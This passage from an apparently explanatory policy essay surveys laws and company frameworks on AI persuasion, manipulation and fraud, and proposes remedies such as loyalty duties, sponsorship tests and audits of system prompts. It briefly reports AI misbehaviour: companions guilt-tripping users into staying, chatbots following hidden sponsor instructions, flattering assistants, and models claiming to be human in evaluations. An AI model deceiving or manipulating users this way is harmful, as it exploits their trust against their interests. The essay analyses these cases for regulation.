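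The law excludes chatbots that only do customer service, so it doesn't cover the shopping assistant. It may cover general assistants such as ChatGPT, where most people in the British survey went for emotional support, depending on how courts interpret "social needs". An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to prevent certain tricks for keeping people engaged, such as rewards at unpredictable intervals. Legislators removed that requirement, and the final law doesn't stop a companion from making its user feel guilty for leaving.

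California also has an older law that deals more directly with persuasion. Since 2019 it has been illegal there to pass a bot off as human in order to sell people something or influence their vote. The law doesn't regulate the bot's arguments, and a campaign can comply by disclosing that it is using a bot.

### British banks and Chinese companions

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers tricked by fraudsters into sending money by bank transfer within the UK. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the bank may deduct up to £100. The customer's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half of the refund.

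The receiving bank now pays half of each refund, which gives it a reason to care who opens its accounts. Before, it had little to lose by holding an account for a thief. A change to the law made the same month also lets banks delay a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual. Neither measure requires anyone to prove that AI was involved, or to decide whether the victim was persuaded or manipulated.

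The refund rule leaves out some common scams. It doesn't apply to payments sent abroad, or to money that victims move to an account of their own, such as one at a cryptocurrency exchange, before sending it to the fraudster. Romance-baiting often works this way. A bank can also refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. A refund doesn't recover the money from the fraudster, so banks and eventually their customers bear the loss.

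The opposite approach is to regulate the relationship between the user and the AI. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with people. The draft would require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. It would also prohibit companies from using "emotional traps" to lead people into unreasonable decisions, and from designing a service to replace social contact or create dependence.

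This would cover the manipulative farewells that California's law does not. But "emotional traps" and "unreasonable decisions" are vague terms, and the same draft barred content that endangers national security or spreads rumours. In a country that censors political speech, officials could use rules like these to control what chatbots discuss as well as how they treat their users.

### What developers count as dangerous

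Some developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, but they disagree about whether to include persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks. At the highest level of persuasion risk, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. OpenAI judged that GPT-4o had barely reached "medium", the second of four levels.

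In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories. To stay on the list, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI defined severe as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for models, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole.

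Fraud figures support part of this argument. All the internet crime reported to the FBI in 2025 cost far less than hundreds of billions of dollars, and only a small part of it had a reported link to AI. Mass political persuasion would also probably happen gradually. But the experiments that tested AI against professional persuaders have since shown that persuasion can be measured. And because OpenAI dropped the category, its framework no longer sets a level of persuasiveness at which the company would have to add safeguards before releasing a model.

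Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro and reported that it had not reached the threshold. Akbulut and colleagues later published details of the test method.

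The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, treats harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed it. OpenAI has therefore agreed to assess the risk of manipulation in Europe, although its own framework has stopped tracking it.

| Document | What it covers | How much harm it takes |
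|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, 2023 | Persuasion of any kind | At the top level, almost anyone acts against their own interest |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Does not track persuasion | None set |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do | Each developer defines what is acceptable |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Manipulation in high-stakes situations | Severe harm on a large scale |
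| AI Act, Article 5 | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Significant harm to a person or group |

Akbulut and colleagues point out that the AI Act and the code both define manipulation mainly by its results. They argue that developers also need to examine the methods a model uses, because before release they can reliably observe how the model behaves but not how it will affect millions of users. Examining methods makes sense for testing but would be a riskier basis for fines, because people often disagree about which messages are manipulative.

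Company thresholds like these are designed for catastrophes, but most of the harm in the evidence so far is smaller. A scam that ruins a thousand pensioners would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The thresholds can still be useful, but they can't replace consumer protection.

### The case for new rules, and against them

Supporters of new rules can point out that a company needs only one instruction to change what its chatbot tells millions of people. A company that wanted human sales staff to disparage rival products would have to train thousands of them, and some would complain or talk to a journalist.

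The influence is also hard to see. Most people who used the persuasive chatbot in the sponsored-book experiment reported no bias. Regulators depend heavily on complaints, and people don't complain about things they haven't noticed, so a regulator may never hear of a practice even where consumer law already forbids it. This seems a better argument for giving regulators access to evidence than for banning more practices.

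Conflicts of interest are another reason for more rules. Many countries have special rules for doctors, lawyers and financial advisers, because their clients can't easily judge the advice and have to depend on it. People now ask chatbots about the same subjects, often without knowing who pays for the answer or what the operator wants.

Opponents reply that fraud is already illegal in every relevant country. They argue that someone willing to break the law on fraud will also break a law on chatbots, and can run an open model that no supplier can switch off. This is convincing for the fraudsters, but it doesn't apply to the banks, social networks and AI companies whose services they use, because these are lawful businesses that respond to fines and legal claims.

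The objection to vague bans is stronger. Article 5 depends on words such as "appreciably" and "significant", and the Commission needed dozens of pages to explain them. A health service that feared a €35 million fine might stop giving accurate descriptions of what measles does to a child. It might also decide against a chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories. In the United States, a law against persuasive political chatbots would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects political speech very strongly.

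Both sides are partly right because they tend to be thinking of different persuaders. New bans on persuasion would add little against criminals. They could work against lawful businesses, but only if they described conduct that a company can recognise in advance and a regulator can test.

### A duty of loyalty

Bruce Schneier and others want companies that run AI assistants to have a duty, like a doctor's or lawyer's, to put their users' interests ahead of their own. The duty would suit a general assistant that people consult about their health, money or relationships. It would make less sense for a shop's chatbot, because customers expect a shop to sell them things.

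In the case of the nurse who asks her employer's chatbot about extra shifts, the hospital would have to either offer her a confidential adviser that served her interests or tell her plainly that the chatbot worked for the hospital. It could not invite her to confide in the chatbot and then use what she said about her unpaid bills to get her to take a shift.

A duty of loyalty could also help honest companies compete. People trusted a flattering AI more than a critical one, so a company whose assistant tells users when they are wrong may lose those users to a rival. If every company had the same duty, each would lose fewer users by being honest.

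But someone would have to decide what is in the user's interest. This is easy when the choice is between two index funds that differ only in fees, but very hard when someone asks whether to leave a marriage. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen, criticising a similar proposal for social media companies in 2019, also argued that a company whose profits come from advertising can't easily be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. The duty would probably work best as a few specific prohibitions, for example on using what someone has confided to sell them something, or on taking a payment to change the advice.

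### Keeping payment out of the advice

A rule could let companies sell ad space next to an answer but ban them from selling influence over the answer itself. The book experiment suggests that this is the right distinction, because the sales pitch had far more effect than listing the sponsored books first. OpenAI already promises this separation in ChatGPT, so for OpenAI the rule would mainly make that promise legally binding.

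A regulator could test compliance without having to establish anyone's intent. It could ask an assistant to compare the same two coffee machines 1,000 times, with a coin flip deciding each time which manufacturer was the sponsor. If the assistant described a machine less favorably when the other manufacturer was paying, payment had affected the advice. This would catch misleading statements that are true as well as lies, because the test doesn't depend on whether each sentence is true.

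Financial advice offers a precedent. At the end of 2012 the UK banned advisers from taking commission on the investment products they recommended to ordinary customers. This removed an obvious reason to recommend the wrong product. But clients then had to pay openly for advice, and many people with small savings went without it. A similar rule for AI assistants would avoid most of that problem if it still allowed separate advertisements, because advertising could still pay for free ones.

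### Inspecting operators' instructions

Regulators could also require large operators to keep dated copies of their system prompts and show them to an independent auditor. Operators would need to save every version, because prompts can change quickly, as when xAI altered Grok's instructions three times within a week. The auditor could keep the copies confidential, which would protect trade secrets better than publishing them.

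An audit like this would have caught the hidden instruction in the book experiment immediately, but it would miss the thief with the budgeting app, whose instructions look just like an honest firm's. It would also miss a bias that a company had trained into its model, so auditors would need to test the chatbot's behaviour too. Since a small shop could hardly afford any of this, the requirement makes most sense for assistants with millions of users.

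The EU's law on digital services already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the risks they pose to society and submit to independent audits. The EU's 2026 regulation also makes these assessments and audits the starting point for checking AI systems that are part of such a platform or count as one. Legislators could state explicitly that auditors should examine sponsorship and operators' instructions.

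### Making platforms pay

Many scams begin with an advertisement or a message on a social network, yet in the UK only the banks have to refund the victim. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in 1,000 advertisers is a fraudster who takes £20,000 from users, and that a £2 identity check on every advertiser would stop half of the fraudsters. The check would save users an average of £10 per advertiser, but a platform that pays for none of the losses has no financial reason to do it. If the platform paid a quarter of the losses, the check would save it £2.50 per advertiser, 50p more than it costs.

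EU negotiators agreed on a limited version of this idea in November 2025. If a platform knows about fraudulent content and doesn't remove it, a bank that has refunded the victim could claim the money from the platform. This is fair to platforms, but it gives them little reason to look for fraud. If they were liable for all fraudulent content, they might become too cautious and reject honest advertisers who looked slightly unusual.

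Liability for the developers of AI models is harder to design, since a developer may see only friendly messages. A possible template is the new ban, in the EU's 2026 regulation, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. A supplier breaks this ban if it intended its system for that purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has no reasonable safeguards against them.

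The same test would work for a chatbot that claims to be human when someone sincerely asks. Models have already done this in evaluations, so a developer could not call it unforeseeable, and a regulator could check whether the developer had fixed it. The test would not work for manipulation in general, because a regulator can't tell whether a result is reproducible until people agree on what counts as manipulation.
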